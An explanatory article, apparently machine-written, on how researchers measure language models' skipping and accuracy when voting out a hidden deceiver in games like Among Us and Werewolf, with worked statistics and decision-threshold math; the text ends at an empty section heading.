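# How language models vote in groups: skipping, caution and accuracy in finding a deceiver

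## Games in which a group votes on a hidden deceiver

In hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, a few players secretly work against the rest. Only they know who is on the secret side, and the other players have to find them by watching, talking and voting. Well-known examples are Among Us, Werewolf and Mafia. Depending on the game, the secret side consists of impostors, werewolves or mafiosi, and the players hunting them are crewmates or villagers. Here, "deceiver" means any player on the secret side, and "majority side" means everyone trying to vote the deceivers out.

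Researchers now have language models play these games against one another. The games are convenient tests because the software assigns and records the roles, so researchers can check whether each accusation is right. Much of this work studies how well models lie, but voting well depends on working out who is lying and judging when the evidence is strong enough to act on. In many versions, a player may skip, which means voting to remove nobody. A model that skips often may be careful or may have no idea who the deceiver is, and win-loss records don't distinguish between the two.

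### One round with five players

Chi, Mao and Tang (2024), in *AMONGAGENTS*, built a text-only version of Among Us. *Lies We Can See* (2026) calls it the canonical text-based simulator of the game, and several later studies adapt it. One adaptation is AmongUs-X, which Mirakhor (2026) presents in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*. The smallest AmongUs-X set-up has four crewmates, one deceiver and a limit of 20 time steps.

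The players move around a spaceship with 14 rooms. Each crewmate learns its own role and receives a list of tasks to do in particular rooms. The deceiver learns that it is the impostor and, because there is only one, knows that everyone else is a crewmate. It also receives a list of fake tasks, which look exactly like real ones to anyone else in the room.

On its turn, a player sees only which room it is in, who else is there, and any murder or vent use in front of it. It then picks one action, such as walking to the next room or working on a task. The deceiver can also travel through the vents, which crewmates cannot use, or kill a crewmate in the same room. After a kill, it must wait three time steps before killing again.

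Suppose Blue is the deceiver and kills Cyan in Electrical when nobody else is there. White later finds the body and reports it, which starts a meeting. (A player can also start one by pressing the emergency button, up to twice in a game.) All four survivors, including Blue, speak once in each of three rounds. In the first round they say where they have been and what they saw. In the second they compare stories and accuse one another, and in the third they say how they plan to vote. Then they all vote at the same time.

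White and Orange vote for Blue, Black skips, and Blue votes for Black. Blue has a plurality, meaning more votes than anyone else, and is ejected, or removed from the game. Since Blue was the only deceiver, the crewmates win. If Orange had also skipped, Blue and Black would have tied with one vote each, the meeting would have ended without an ejection, and all four players would have returned to the map.

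The crewmates can also win by finishing all their tasks, including those of the dead. The deceiver wins once the living crewmates no longer outnumber the living deceivers, or if time runs out before every task is finished. Ejecting a crewmate by mistake therefore helps the deceiver directly. If the meeting had ejected Black, Blue would have needed only one more kill to reach one against one, instead of the two needed when nobody is ejected.

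Werewolf and Mafia are close variants of each other. The deceivers choose a victim each night, and the survivors talk and vote by day. The games have no map or tasks, so most players have little evidence except what the others say. A few players have special powers, such as the Seer in Werewolf, who can learn another player's true role.

### How a language model casts a vote

Each player is a separate run of a language model, and its only information about the game is the text that the software puts in its prompt. In AmongAgents, a crewmate's prompt contains instructions for the role, the current room and the players in it, recent observations, the player's past actions, its tasks and the actions available to it. In a sample prompt from Chi and colleagues, the only observation is a murder by Player 1, and the available actions include calling a meeting. The model's reply has three labelled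 parts: a summary of events, its reasoning and its chosen action. The software carries out the action and copies the summary into the next prompt, where it serves as the player's memory between turns.

During a meeting, the prompt also includes the transcript of the discussion. In AmongUs-X, the model reasons in writing and finishes with a line tagged as a vote, containing a player's name or the word Skip. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead tied each legal choice to a single token, the unit in which a model produces text, and restricted the model to those tokens. This let them measure the probability the model gave each choice, which they also did before the discussion and after each message.

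Mirakhor ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their output partly random. The same prompt can lead to an accusation on one run and a skip on the next, so a single vote is weak evidence of a model's habits.

Prompts also differ in how much help they give. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, supplied only the rules, with no examples, strategies or personalities. The AmongUs-X software compares players' claims about where they were with the true record of their movements, and adds the words "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts when a claim is false. A correct vote after such a note requires less skill at detecting lies than one without it, so accuracy figures from different versions are hard to compare directly.

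Researchers can also test voting without a live game. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which the model reads a Werewolf transcript containing everything that one player could observe, and imagines that it has reached the last daytime vote. It must reason first and then choose whether to vote to eliminate a player called Jamie. Researchers can therefore give every model the same evidence, which is rarely possible in live games.

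### Skips and abstentions

A skip is a ballot for removing nobody and counts against the ballots that name a player, whereas a player who abstains casts no ballot and leaves the decision to the others. The two can produce opposite results, though people treat them as much the same in everyday speech.

Suppose that in a meeting of six living players, two vote for the deceiver, three decline to name anyone, and the deceiver votes for an innocent player. If declining counts as a vote for nobody, "nobody" beats the deceiver 3 to 2 and everyone stays. If declining counts as an abstention, only three votes remain, and the deceiver is voted out 2 to 1. The same three players, with the same doubts, therefore block the deceiver's removal under the first rule but not under the second.

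The original Among Us counts skips as votes. According to the Among Us Wiki, no player is ejected if the skip option gets the most votes, if no one votes, or if there is a tie for first place, including a tie between a player and the skip option.

The option's name does not show how it is counted. Sarkar and colleagues call theirs "abstain", but nobody leaves when it gets the most votes, so it is a skip. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, required each player to vote privately for a player or for "abstain/skip". The player with the most votes leaves, and a tie removes nobody. They do not specify whether skips count against accusations, so it is unclear whether a player with two votes leaves when three players skip. They also use "abstention" for a missing message in the discussion. Comparing skip rates across studies therefore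 requires checking each study's counting rule.

The option to abstain is older than these experiments with language models. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) gave it to trained agents that were not language models. Ejecting a player took at least half the votes of all active players, so abstaining made ejection harder.

### Games that offer a skip and games that force a name

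Text versions of Among Us usually let players skip the vote, including those by Milkowski and Weninger, Sarkar and colleagues, and Mirakhor. The game in *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also allows skipping, although its players never talk. They vote based on what they have seen, because the researchers wanted to test inference from behaviour without persuasion.

Voting rules vary more in Werewolf. In a game printed in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), the moderator lists the living players and adds "pass" as the last option. In four consecutive votes, two players name someone and two pass. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) requires a majority to remove a player. Under that rule, a day without a removal doesn't prove that anyone skipped, because every player may have named a suspect without any suspect receiving a majority.

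Other games require every player to name a suspect. In "Who is the Spy?", a word game that *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) adapts for four model players, each player must vote for one of the other three. A player that suspects it is the spy votes at random. The civilians win if the player with the most votes is a spy and lose otherwise. The formula for choosing a target uses the voter's confidence that each of the others is a spy, but the paper uses a simplified version in which that confidence is 1 for one player and 0 for the other two.

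When the rules require every player to vote for someone, the voting record doesn't distinguish players that were nearly certain from players that were guessing and would have skipped if allowed. After a game in AmongAgents, the experimenters asked a model playing a crewmate which of its decisions it would change. It picked an early skip, and replied that it had been unsure and "didn't want to wrongfully accuse anyone without more evidence". The model produced this explanation after the game, so it may not be the real cause of the skip. But if the rules had required a name, the model's guess would have been recorded as an ordinary accusation.

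If models can skip a vote, researchers can measure how often a model accuses someone separately from how often its accusations are right. A forced vote combines the two figures. Researchers cannot tell from the skip option alone why a model uses it.

### Chance level

Voting accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, which is the accuracy of a player who names another living player at random. Chance level applies to the majority side, since deceivers already know the roles. If *n* players are alive and *d* of them are deceivers, a player on that side can name *n* − 1 others, and a random choice is right with probability *d* / (*n* − 1).

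In a game with seven players and two deceivers, an innocent player who votes at random for someone else has a 2 in 6 chance of picking a deceiver. That chance rises to 2 in 5 after one innocent player dies or is voted out, and to 2 in 4 after a second. If a third goes, two innocent players and two deceivers remain, and under the usual rule the game ends.

| Players alive | Chance level with two deceivers | Chance level with one deceiver |
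|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 in 6 (33%) | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 6 | 2 in 5 (40%) | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| 5 | 2 in 4 (50%) | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| 4 | game over | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| 3 | game over | 1 in 2 (50%) |

Ejecting a deceiver instead makes the next one harder to find by luck. If a group of seven removes one of its two deceivers at the first vote, a crewmate's chance of guessing correctly at random drops from 2 in 6 to 1 in 5. The rules can also change when the game ends. Under the rules Golechha and Garriga-Alonso state, the deceivers win if they outnumber the crewmates or if the game reaches a limit of 50 time steps, so equal numbers alone do not end it. A vote could therefore take place with two crewmates and two deceivers left, when a crewmate guessing at random would be right 2 times in 3.

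Studies often give a single baseline for a whole set of games. Shindo and colleagues, whose adversarial games have five crewmates and two deceivers, compare their models with a random baseline of 33%. This is the chance that a crewmate in a full group, guessing among the six other players, picks a deceiver. Once crewmates start to die, a random guess is right more often, so a model can appear to match or beat chance in later votes when it has done worse.

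The definition excludes skips. In a full group of seven, a program that chose at random among all the options on a ballot, including Skip, would name a deceiver on 2 of every 7 ballots. Among the ballots on which it named somebody, the share would still be 2 in 6.

A player can score above chance without any skill at judging what people say. With four players alive and one deceiver, a crewmate who guesses blindly among the other three is right one time in three. If the crewmate was standing next to one of them when the murder happened elsewhere, it can rule that player out, and a blind guess between the remaining two is right half the time.

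## Computing skip rate and accuracy from a record of votes

Each time a majority-side player gets a chance to vote, it skips, names a deceiver or names an innocent player. Counts of these three outcomes are enough to calculate all the basic measures of voting. Call the number of chances *N*, the skips *S*, the correct votes *C* and the wrong votes *W*, so that *N* = *S* + *C* + *W*. Then:

- Skip rate = *S* / *N*
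- Accuracy of cast votes = *C* / (*C* + *W*)
- Hit rate = *C* / *N*
- Wrong-vote rate = *W* / *N*

The skip rate, hit rate and wrong-vote rate add up to 1. Accuracy leaves out the skips, so its denominator is *C* + *W*. If a model skips every time, that denominator is zero and its accuracy is undefined.

A model names somebody in (*C* + *W*) / *N* of its chances, which is the same as 1 minus its skip rate. Multiplying this by its accuracy gives the hit rate, because *C* + *W* cancels out:

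(1 − skip rate) × accuracy = (*C* + *W*) / *N* × *C* / (*C* + *W*) = *C* / *N* = hit rate

The wrong-vote rate is likewise (1 − skip rate) × (1 − accuracy). A model's skip rate and accuracy therefore determine the other two measures.

In an invented record, two models each have 100 chances to vote. Model A skips 60 times and is right in 28 of its 40 votes. Model B skips 10 times and is right in 45 of its 90 votes.

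| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy of cast votes | 70% (28 of 40) | 50% (45 of 90) |
| Hit rate | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong-vote rate | 12% | 45% |

Model A is more accurate when it votes and accuses far fewer innocent players, but Model B names a deceiver much more often. Which record is better depends on how much a correct vote helps and how much a wrong one hurts.

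### What accuracy leaves out

Shindo and colleagues score voting in SocialGrid with a measure they call Detection Accuracy. For a crewmate *i*, they take *V*ᵢ, the set of its votes that named someone, and *I*, the set of impostors:

DAᵢ = |{*v* ∈ *V*ᵢ : target(*v*) ∈ *I*}| / |*V*ᵢ|

The accuracy of cast votes is the number of votes for an impostor divided by the number of votes for anyone, so skips are left out. Model A would score 70% and Model B 50%, but the scores would not show that A had skipped six times as often. A model that skipped 99 times and made one lucky guess would score 100%. A model with 70% accuracy could have a hit rate anywhere from just above zero to 70%.

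Shindo and colleagues analysed 64,184 crewmate votes that named someone, but they give no matching count of skips, so readers cannot calculate the hit rate. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a similar game for models that read both images and text, with five innocent players and one deceiver. They list skip rate and voting accuracy as separate measures, but their main results table has a column for accuracy and not for skip rate.

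### Votes and meetings

The skip rate for individual votes can differ greatly from the share of meetings that end without an ejection. Suppose six players are alive, two skip, and the other four each name a different person. Under the rules of Yuan and colleagues, the player with the most votes is ejected unless there is a tie or skipping gets the most votes. Here skipping gets the most, with two votes, so nobody is ejected, even though four of the six players accused someone. If those four had all named the same person, the group would have ejected that person, and the skip rate would still have been one third.

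Accuracy has the same problem. Yuan and colleagues also report ejection accuracy, the share of ejections that removed the deceiver. If three players vote for the deceiver and two vote for innocent players, the ejection is correct, but only 60% of the votes are. Meetings without an ejection don't count towards ejection accuracy. Averaged over their 270 games, ejection accuracy was 69.1% and voting accuracy was 72.7%. A study that gives a single "accuracy" figure should specify which one it reports.

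### Whose votes count

Deceivers already know who is on their side, so their votes don't measure how well they can detect a deceiver. Shindo and colleagues recorded 28,158 votes in which an impostor named someone, and none of those votes named the other impostor. One of their tables lists the crewmates' accuracy over all 64,184 of their votes as 40.2%. Including the impostors' votes would lower this to about 28%, even though the crewmates' votes hadn't changed.

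Deceivers' votes can also raise measured accuracy. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten models through 22 social games, including a six-player Werewolf with two werewolves. When the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, played a werewolf, 36% of its votes named its living partner. A simple count would include these as correct accusations. *Beyond Survival* (2025) objects to measuring inference through votes because players may vote deceptively. Its tests therefore ask a model separately for its vote and for which players it thinks belong to the other side.

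Even on the majority side, some players have better information than others. He and colleagues include the Seer, who can inspect other players, in their figures for the village. When they removed the discussion from Werewolf, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, while the other villagers did so 40% of the time, about as often as random voters would. A combined figure would make the group seem to have some skill at reading behaviour, even though the Seer's advantage came from looking at a card.

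### Replies the software cannot use

When a model's reply contains no readable vote, the SocialGym software treats it as no action, which in a vote means an abstention. Counting every ballot that named nobody therefore mixes formatting errors with deliberate abstentions. If, in 100 votes, a model chose to skip 5 times and sent 6 unreadable replies, its apparent skip rate would be 11%, more than double the true rate of 5%.

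This error makes weak models look cautious. Across all the games, the share of replies that the software could not use as written ranged from 0.6% for GPT-5-mini to 11.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the failures came from a card-trading game, and without it the range was 0.05% to 5.9%. These figures cover every kind of move, so the rate for votes alone may differ.

A study needs to count unusable replies as a fourth outcome, *U*, so that *N* = *S* + *C* + *W* + *U*. The hit rate then equals (1 − skip rate − unusable rate) × accuracy. The study also needs a rule for readable votes that make no sense, such as a vote for a dead player, which He and colleagues count as wrong.

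### Chance level as the group shrinks

Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed chance level of 33% is too low once crewmates start to die. They defend it by arguing that most votes happen early, and that a low chance level strengthens their negative finding because models do not exceed even that.

The second argument applies to a model that scores below 33%, as long as both impostors are still in the game. It doesn't apply to a model that scores above 33%, because that model may have cast many of its votes in small groups. After a full group ejects an impostor, 33% is too high a threshold for the next vote.

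It is better to calculate the chance level separately for each vote cast and then average the results. Suppose a model casts 40 votes with seven players alive, 30 with six and 30 with five, and there are always two deceivers. Random guessing would get about 13 votes right in the first set, 12 in the second and 15 in the third, or 40 out of 100. A model with 40% accuracy would therefore be no better than chance, although it would appear to beat the fixed level by 7 points. The average should include only votes that named someone, because a model that skips early and votes late has easier guesses than one that votes throughout.

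### Early and late meetings

Evidence also builds up during a game, so late votes can be easier regardless of group size. Two equally good models might each be right in 40% of their early votes and 70% of their late ones. If the first casts 80 early votes and 20 late ones, its overall accuracy is 46%. If the second skips more of the early votes and casts 50 of each, its overall accuracy is 55%. The second model would seem better at finding the deceiver only because a larger share of its votes came late.

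Pooling votes across days can also hide that models' accuracy changed in opposite directions. In Werewolf, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 73% on the first day to 86% on the second, while Gemma3-4B's fell from 42% to 16%. The pooled figures were 77% for GPT-5-mini and 36% for Gemma3-4B. Comparing days also needs some care, because Gemma3-4B's second-day figure is based on only 25 votes, and only games that have not already ended have a second day.

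Averaging accuracy over games can give a different result from pooling all the votes. If a model casts one vote in one game and gets it right, then casts nine in another and gets three right, its average accuracy per game is 67%, but its accuracy over all ten votes is 40%. Yuan and colleagues report averages over games, so their figures are not directly comparable with pooled ones. The formula linking hit rate to skip rate holds for pooled counts but can fail for averages over games.

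Shindo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 29.9% across 36 pairings of models, compared with 40.2% for their pooled votes. Their chance level falls between the two figures. The paper does not explain the gap, but it could arise if the pairings had different numbers of votes.

### Putting an interval on a rate

Suppose a model is right in 38 of 60 votes, or 63%. Another 60 votes would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the figure is because of the small number of votes. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

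The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates based on small counts. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of votes and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it has these two parts:

Centre = (*p* + *z*² / 2*n*) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

Half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

For 38 of 60, the centre is 0.625 and the half-width is 0.118, so the interval runs from about 51% to 74%. The centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed 63% is, and this shift is larger when there are fewer votes.

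A simpler formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), works badly near 0% and 100%. For a model that is right in all of 10 votes, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) reports an interval of 90.7% to 99.3% for a language model that agreed with human labels in 95 of 100 cases. That interval matches the simpler formula; the Wilson interval is 88.8% to 97.8%.

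Skipping makes accuracy harder to measure because it leaves fewer votes to count. Models A and B had the same number of chances to vote, but A skipped more often. A's 28 correct votes out of 40 give an accuracy interval of 55% to 82%, while B's 45 out of 90 give 40% to 60%.

These intervals are correct only if the votes are independent, and votes in the same meeting usually are not, because the players have all heard the same discussion and may copy one another. In a word game called Insider, He and colleagues saw players run by Qwen3-1.7B repeat one player's accusation word for word. Four votes that follow one accusation give much less information than four separate judgments, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole games. They draw games at random from the record, with repeats, recalculate the rate, and do this many times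 to see how much it varies. He and colleagues use a version of this method to compare prompts, but not to test voting against chance.

### Testing a model against chance

For that test, He and colleagues use only the majority side's votes and calculate the chance level from the targets available to each voter. They credit a model with a reliable advantage only if its whole 95% Wilson interval lies above the chance level. A model that was right in 38 of 60 votes has an interval that starts at 50.7%, so it would just pass if chance were 50% but fail if chance were 52%.

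A model may fail only because it cast too few votes, so failing doesn't prove that it guesses at random, as He and colleagues point out. A model that is right in 10 of 20 votes has an interval of 30% to 70%, so it fails against a chance level of 33%. Model B has the same accuracy over 90 votes and passes.

The test also groups models that do worse than chance with those that may be guessing. Qwen3-1.7B named a werewolf in 16% of its 125 village votes, compared with the 43% expected from random voting. Its interval, about 11% to 23%, is entirely below chance, but the model gets the same mark in the results as one whose interval includes chance.

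Some passes will also be due to luck. Ten models in six games make 60 tests, and even if every model were guessing, one or two of those tests would probably be passes.

### What a report on voting should state

- The number of chances to vote, skips, correct votes, wrong votes and unusable replies for each model.
- Whose votes it counts, including whether players with special powers are among them.
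- Whether each figure describes votes, meetings or ejections, and whether it is a pooled rate or an average over games.
- The numbers of living players and deceivers at each vote, and the chance level calculated from them.
- Separate results for early and late meetings.
- The number of games, and an interval for each rate with the method used to calculate it.

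## Deciding when a skip is the right vote

Whether a player should skip depends on how likely its accusation is to be right, how much a right ejection helps, and how much a wrong one hurts. With numbers for all three, a short calculation gives the best choice. The harm from skipping is hard to estimate, because the deceiver usually gets to kill again afterwards.

### The voting threshold

Suppose that ejecting a deceiver is worth *G*, ejecting an innocent player costs *L*, and skipping is worth 0. A player believes with probability *p* that its main suspect is a deceiver, and its ballot will decide whether the group ejects that suspect. On average, the accusation is worth

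*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is more than 0 when *p*(*G* + *L*) is more than *L*, so the player should accuse when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the voting threshold. It is 1/2 if a wrong ejection loses as much as a right one gains, 2/3 if it loses twice as much, and 1/3 if it loses half as much. A player that is 60% sure should therefore accuse when the threshold is 1/2 and skip when it is 2/3. If a skip has a value *s* other than 0, the threshold becomes (*L* + *s*) / (*G* + *L*).

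The formula assumes that a voter's ballot can change who is ejected, which isn't true if the group will eject the same player whatever that voter does. A poorly informed player may do better to skip and let better-informed players decide.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when it is best to decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold in the prompts of question-answering tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*. For a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer has to lose 9 points.

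Stating the penalties doesn't reliably make models follow the rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with a right answer worth 1. The confidence above which a model should answer rises from 9% to 99% as the penalty grows, but the models declined to answer hardly any more often. Moon tested small open models and found that the wording of the prompt mattered far more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than 1 percentage point.

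Gemma 27B did better in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). With no threshold in its instructions, it tended to decline questions when its confidence was below about 39%, and it partly adjusted when the prompt stated a threshold. All these tests used factual or exam-style questions, so models may behave differently when they accuse other players. A model's stated probability also may not be accurate enough to use as *p*.

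### SocialGrid's voting rewards

In SocialGrid's rewards for training models, Shindo and colleagues give a crewmate 3 points for voting for an impostor, take away 2 for voting for another crewmate, and give 0.05 for skipping. If a skip were worth 0, voting would earn more on average than skipping when the chance that the suspect is an impostor was above 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.4. The 0.05 points for a skip raise that threshold to 0.41.

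In a full group of seven with two deceivers, a random vote by a crewmate earns 3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3, an average loss of 1/3 of a point, so a crewmate with no evidence should skip. With six players alive, including both deceivers, a random vote breaks even on average, which is still slightly worse than the 0.05 points for skipping. With five, it gains half a point on average, so accusing someone becomes the better choice even without evidence.

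Under these rewards, SocialGrid's crewmates, with a pooled accuracy of 40.2%, would have earned an average of about 0.01 points per vote, less than if they had skipped every time. Votes based on good evidence would have earned much more, though. The models also had no chance to learn from these payoffs. The one training run that Shindo and colleagues describe had a single crewmate and no impostor.

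According to the full table, these rewards apply to each ballot, so a crewmate who votes for an innocent player loses 2 points even if the group ejects nobody. Each crewmate also gains 10 points if its side wins and loses 10 if its side is defeated. That is a difference of 20 points, so a vote that lowers the crewmates' chance of winning by 10 percentage points also lowers the voter's expected score by 2 points, as much as the direct penalty.

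### Models A and B under different payoffs

We can use payoffs to decide which of the two invented models in the previous section has the better record. Model A cast 28 right votes and 12 wrong ones, and Model B cast 45 right and 45 wrong. If a right vote earns 3 points, a wrong vote loses 2 and a skip earns nothing, A scores 84 − 24 = 60 and B scores 135 − 90 = 45.

If a wrong vote costs only 1 point, A scores 72 and B scores 90. The two are level when

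28*G* − 12*L* = 45*G* − 45*L*

which gives *L* = 17/33 × *G*. B therefore overtakes A once a wrong vote costs less than about 0.52 of what a right one earns.

B cast 50 more votes than A, of which 17 were right and 33 were wrong. Those extra votes were right only 34% of the time, so they were worth casting only if the threshold was below 34%. B does worse than A even though its overall accuracy of 50% is well above SocialGrid's threshold, because its more certain votes raise its average. To judge whether a model skips too little, researchers need to look at the accuracy of its least certain votes, since its average accuracy can be above the threshold even if many of its votes should have been skips.

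### What a skip costs in a shrinking group

So far, a skip has been worth nothing or a small fixed amount. In most hidden-role games, its value changes from one meeting to the next because the deceiver kills again before the next vote.

Suppose a game has one deceiver, who removes one innocent player after each vote and wins when only two players are left. A group with no evidence can either eject a living player at random or skip. With *n* players alive, a random ejection finds the deceiver with probability 1 / *n*. This is lower than the 1 / (*n* − 1) chance that a single innocent voter has when guessing, because each innocent player can rule itself out but can't prove its innocence to the others.

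With three players, the group has one vote left and wins 1/3 of the time. If it skips, the deceiver kills someone and wins.

With four players left, a random ejection wins the game for the group 1/4 of the time. A wrong ejection leaves three players, the deceiver kills one of them, and the group loses. If the group skips instead, the deceiver's next kill leaves three players, and a random ejection then wins 1/3 of the time.

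With five players, the group can eject the wrong player once and still win. Its first vote finds the deceiver 1/5 of the time. The other 4/5 of the time, the ejection and the next kill leave three players, and the group then wins 1/3 of the time. Voting therefore gives the group a 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 chance of winning. Skipping leads to the four-player game, which the group wins only 1/3 of the time.

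With six players, voting gives a 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9 chance of winning. Skipping leads to the five-player game, where the chance is 7/15, so skipping is again slightly better.

| Players alive | Chance of winning after a random vote | Chance of winning after a skip | Votes available if the group votes now | Votes available if it skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 (33%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1 | 1 |
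| 5 | 7/15 (47%) | 1/3 (33%) | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4/9 (44%) | 7/15 (47%) | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 19/35 (54%) | 7/15 (47%) | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 8/15 (53%) | 19/35 (54%) | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns show why this pattern occurs. A vote followed by a kill removes two players, while a skip followed by a kill removes one. With six players, the group gets two votes whether or not it skips first, but skipping lets it guess among five and then three players instead of six and then four. With five players, skipping leaves it one vote instead of two. Skipping therefore reduces the number of votes only when the number of players is odd. The group never needs to skip more than once, because each later vote and kill removes two players and keeps the number odd.

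### Adding evidence to the odd-even rule

These chances of winning can replace the fixed rewards in the threshold formula. With five players, the group wins 1/3 of the time after a skip. Ejecting the deceiver guarantees a win, so *G* is 2/3. Ejecting an innocent player leaves three players and the same 1/3 chance as skipping, so *L* is 0. The threshold is therefore 0, and the group should vote however weak its evidence is. With four players, *G* is again 2/3, but ejecting an innocent player loses the game, so *L* is 1/3 and the threshold is 1/3. With six players, the threshold is 1/5.

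This calculation treats the evidence as useless once the meeting ends. Usually the group can still use it later, which strengthens the case for skipping when an even number of players is alive. Suppose four players are alive and the group is 60% sure that a particular player is the deceiver. Ejecting that player now wins 60% of the time. If the group waits, a guilty suspect can still be ejected at the next meeting, so the group loses nothing. If the suspect is innocent, the deceiver may kill it, which clears it and gives the group a one-in-three guess among the others. If the deceiver picks its victims at random, waiting wins 64% of the time.

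With five players and the same suspicion, the group wins 73% of the time if it votes now and 67% if it skips. It should vote now, because it will still have another vote if it is wrong.

A fixed threshold can therefore make players vote when they should skip, or skip when they should vote. With SocialGrid's threshold of 0.41, the four players would accuse their suspect immediately, even though waiting is better. Five players with no evidence would skip, even though a blind vote raises their chance of winning from 33% to 47%. But the calculation leaves out a risk of waiting, which is that if only one player saw the murder, the deceiver can kill that witness before the others are convinced.

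### Mathematical results on Mafia

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008), a mathematical study of the game, proves that when nobody has special powers and every meeting must eject someone, the innocent players' best strategy is to eject a player at random. The players announce numbers at the same moment, and the total determines the target. The choice is random if at least one player's number is truly random, and the innocent majority then votes for that target.

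No procedure can beat random voting, because the deceivers can follow the same procedure and look exactly like everyone else. The proof assumes that players give nothing away by how they talk or vote. Real players do give things away, and language models may too, so random voting is a baseline to beat.

Braverman and colleagues also worked out how many deceivers give both sides an even chance of winning. If no player has special powers, the number grows with the square root of the group's size. In their simulations, it was about 0.64 times the square root, or roughly 64 deceivers among 10,000 players. If one player is a detective who can check another player's role each round, the deceivers need to be a fixed share of the group to have a comparable chance. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, corrected part of the analysis and confirmed the square-root result with tighter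 bounds.

*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) gives the exact chances of winning when players vote at random, again without skips. A lone deceiver among *n* players wins with probability (*n* − 1)!! / *n*!!, where !! means multiplying every second number, counting down, so that 5!! is 5 × 3 × 1. For four players this gives 3/8, or 37.5%. Adding five innocent players raises the deceiver's chance to 40.6%, because the total changes from even to odd.

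The odd-even rule depends on exactly when the game ends, so anyone applying it has to check that first. In Migdał's version, the game continues until only one side is left, so the last two players still vote, and a coin toss settles it. This makes odd totals the bad ones for the group. If players could skip, the advice would also be reversed. With three players left, the group would win 1/3 of the time by voting and half the time by skipping to reach the coin toss.

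Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, added the option to skip and proved when the group should use it against one deceiver who wins when two players are left. If the group starts with an even number of players, it should skip the first vote and never skip again. If it starts with an odd number, it should never skip. The deceiver's chance of winning is (2*k*)!! / (2*k* + 1)!! with either 2*k* + 1 or 2*k* + 2 players. For five or six players, the deceiver's chance is 8/15 and the group's is 7/15, as shown in the table.

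### Several deceivers

The odd-even rule can still hold with two deceivers if they kill only one player between votes, as in Werewolf. Suppose two werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number, and everyone learns the role of each ejected player. With six players alive and no evidence, a group that votes wins 11% of the time, because it must find one werewolf now (probability 2/6) and the other later (1/3). If it skips, five players remain at the next vote, and its chances of finding the two werewolves are 2/5 and then 1/3, so it wins 13% of the time. With seven players, the group wins 23% of the time if it votes and 13% if it skips.

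The rule no longer holds when each deceiver can kill someone. *Blood on the Exceedingly Large Clocktower* (2025), a blog post about a simplified version of the game Blood on the Clocktower, analyzes this case. With two deceivers and four innocent players, a skip allows two kills and loses the game at once, so the group has to vote for someone. A computer search for the best strategy found that, with two deceivers, skipping is worthwhile only when the number of innocent players is 26, 29, 32 and so on. With three deceivers, the smallest such number is 1,144. Experiments with language models use much smaller groups, so under these rules a group without evidence should always vote for someone.

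Deceivers can also gain by killing fewer players than they could. In the same post, two deceivers face five innocent players. If the deceivers kill two, the innocent players win 13.3% of the time. If they kill only one, the innocent players would prefer to skip, but the threat of a double kill forces them to vote with six players left, and they win 11.1% of the time.

A lone deceiver can likewise choose not to kill, if the rules allow it. With four players alive, the group wants to skip, and the deceiver would rather leave four players alive than three. Both sides could then wait forever, so Brand and the blog post each require at least one kill per round. In Among Us the deceiver chooses when to kill, so the group can't count on a skip to turn an even number of players into an odd one.

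### What an ejection reveals

With one deceiver, the group learns from a wrong ejection only that the ejected player was innocent. With several, the ejected player's role also gives clues about the players who accused or defended them. A wrong ejection then has some value, which reduces *L* and lowers the threshold.

If the game keeps roles secret, the group may not know how many deceivers are left. In the blog post's example with two deceivers and eight innocent players, the deceivers sometimes kill only one player after a wrong ejection, so that the group thinks it has already caught a deceiver. With best play on both sides, this bluff lowers the group's chance of winning only slightly, from 21.52% to 21.48%.

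### Evidence that grows with waiting

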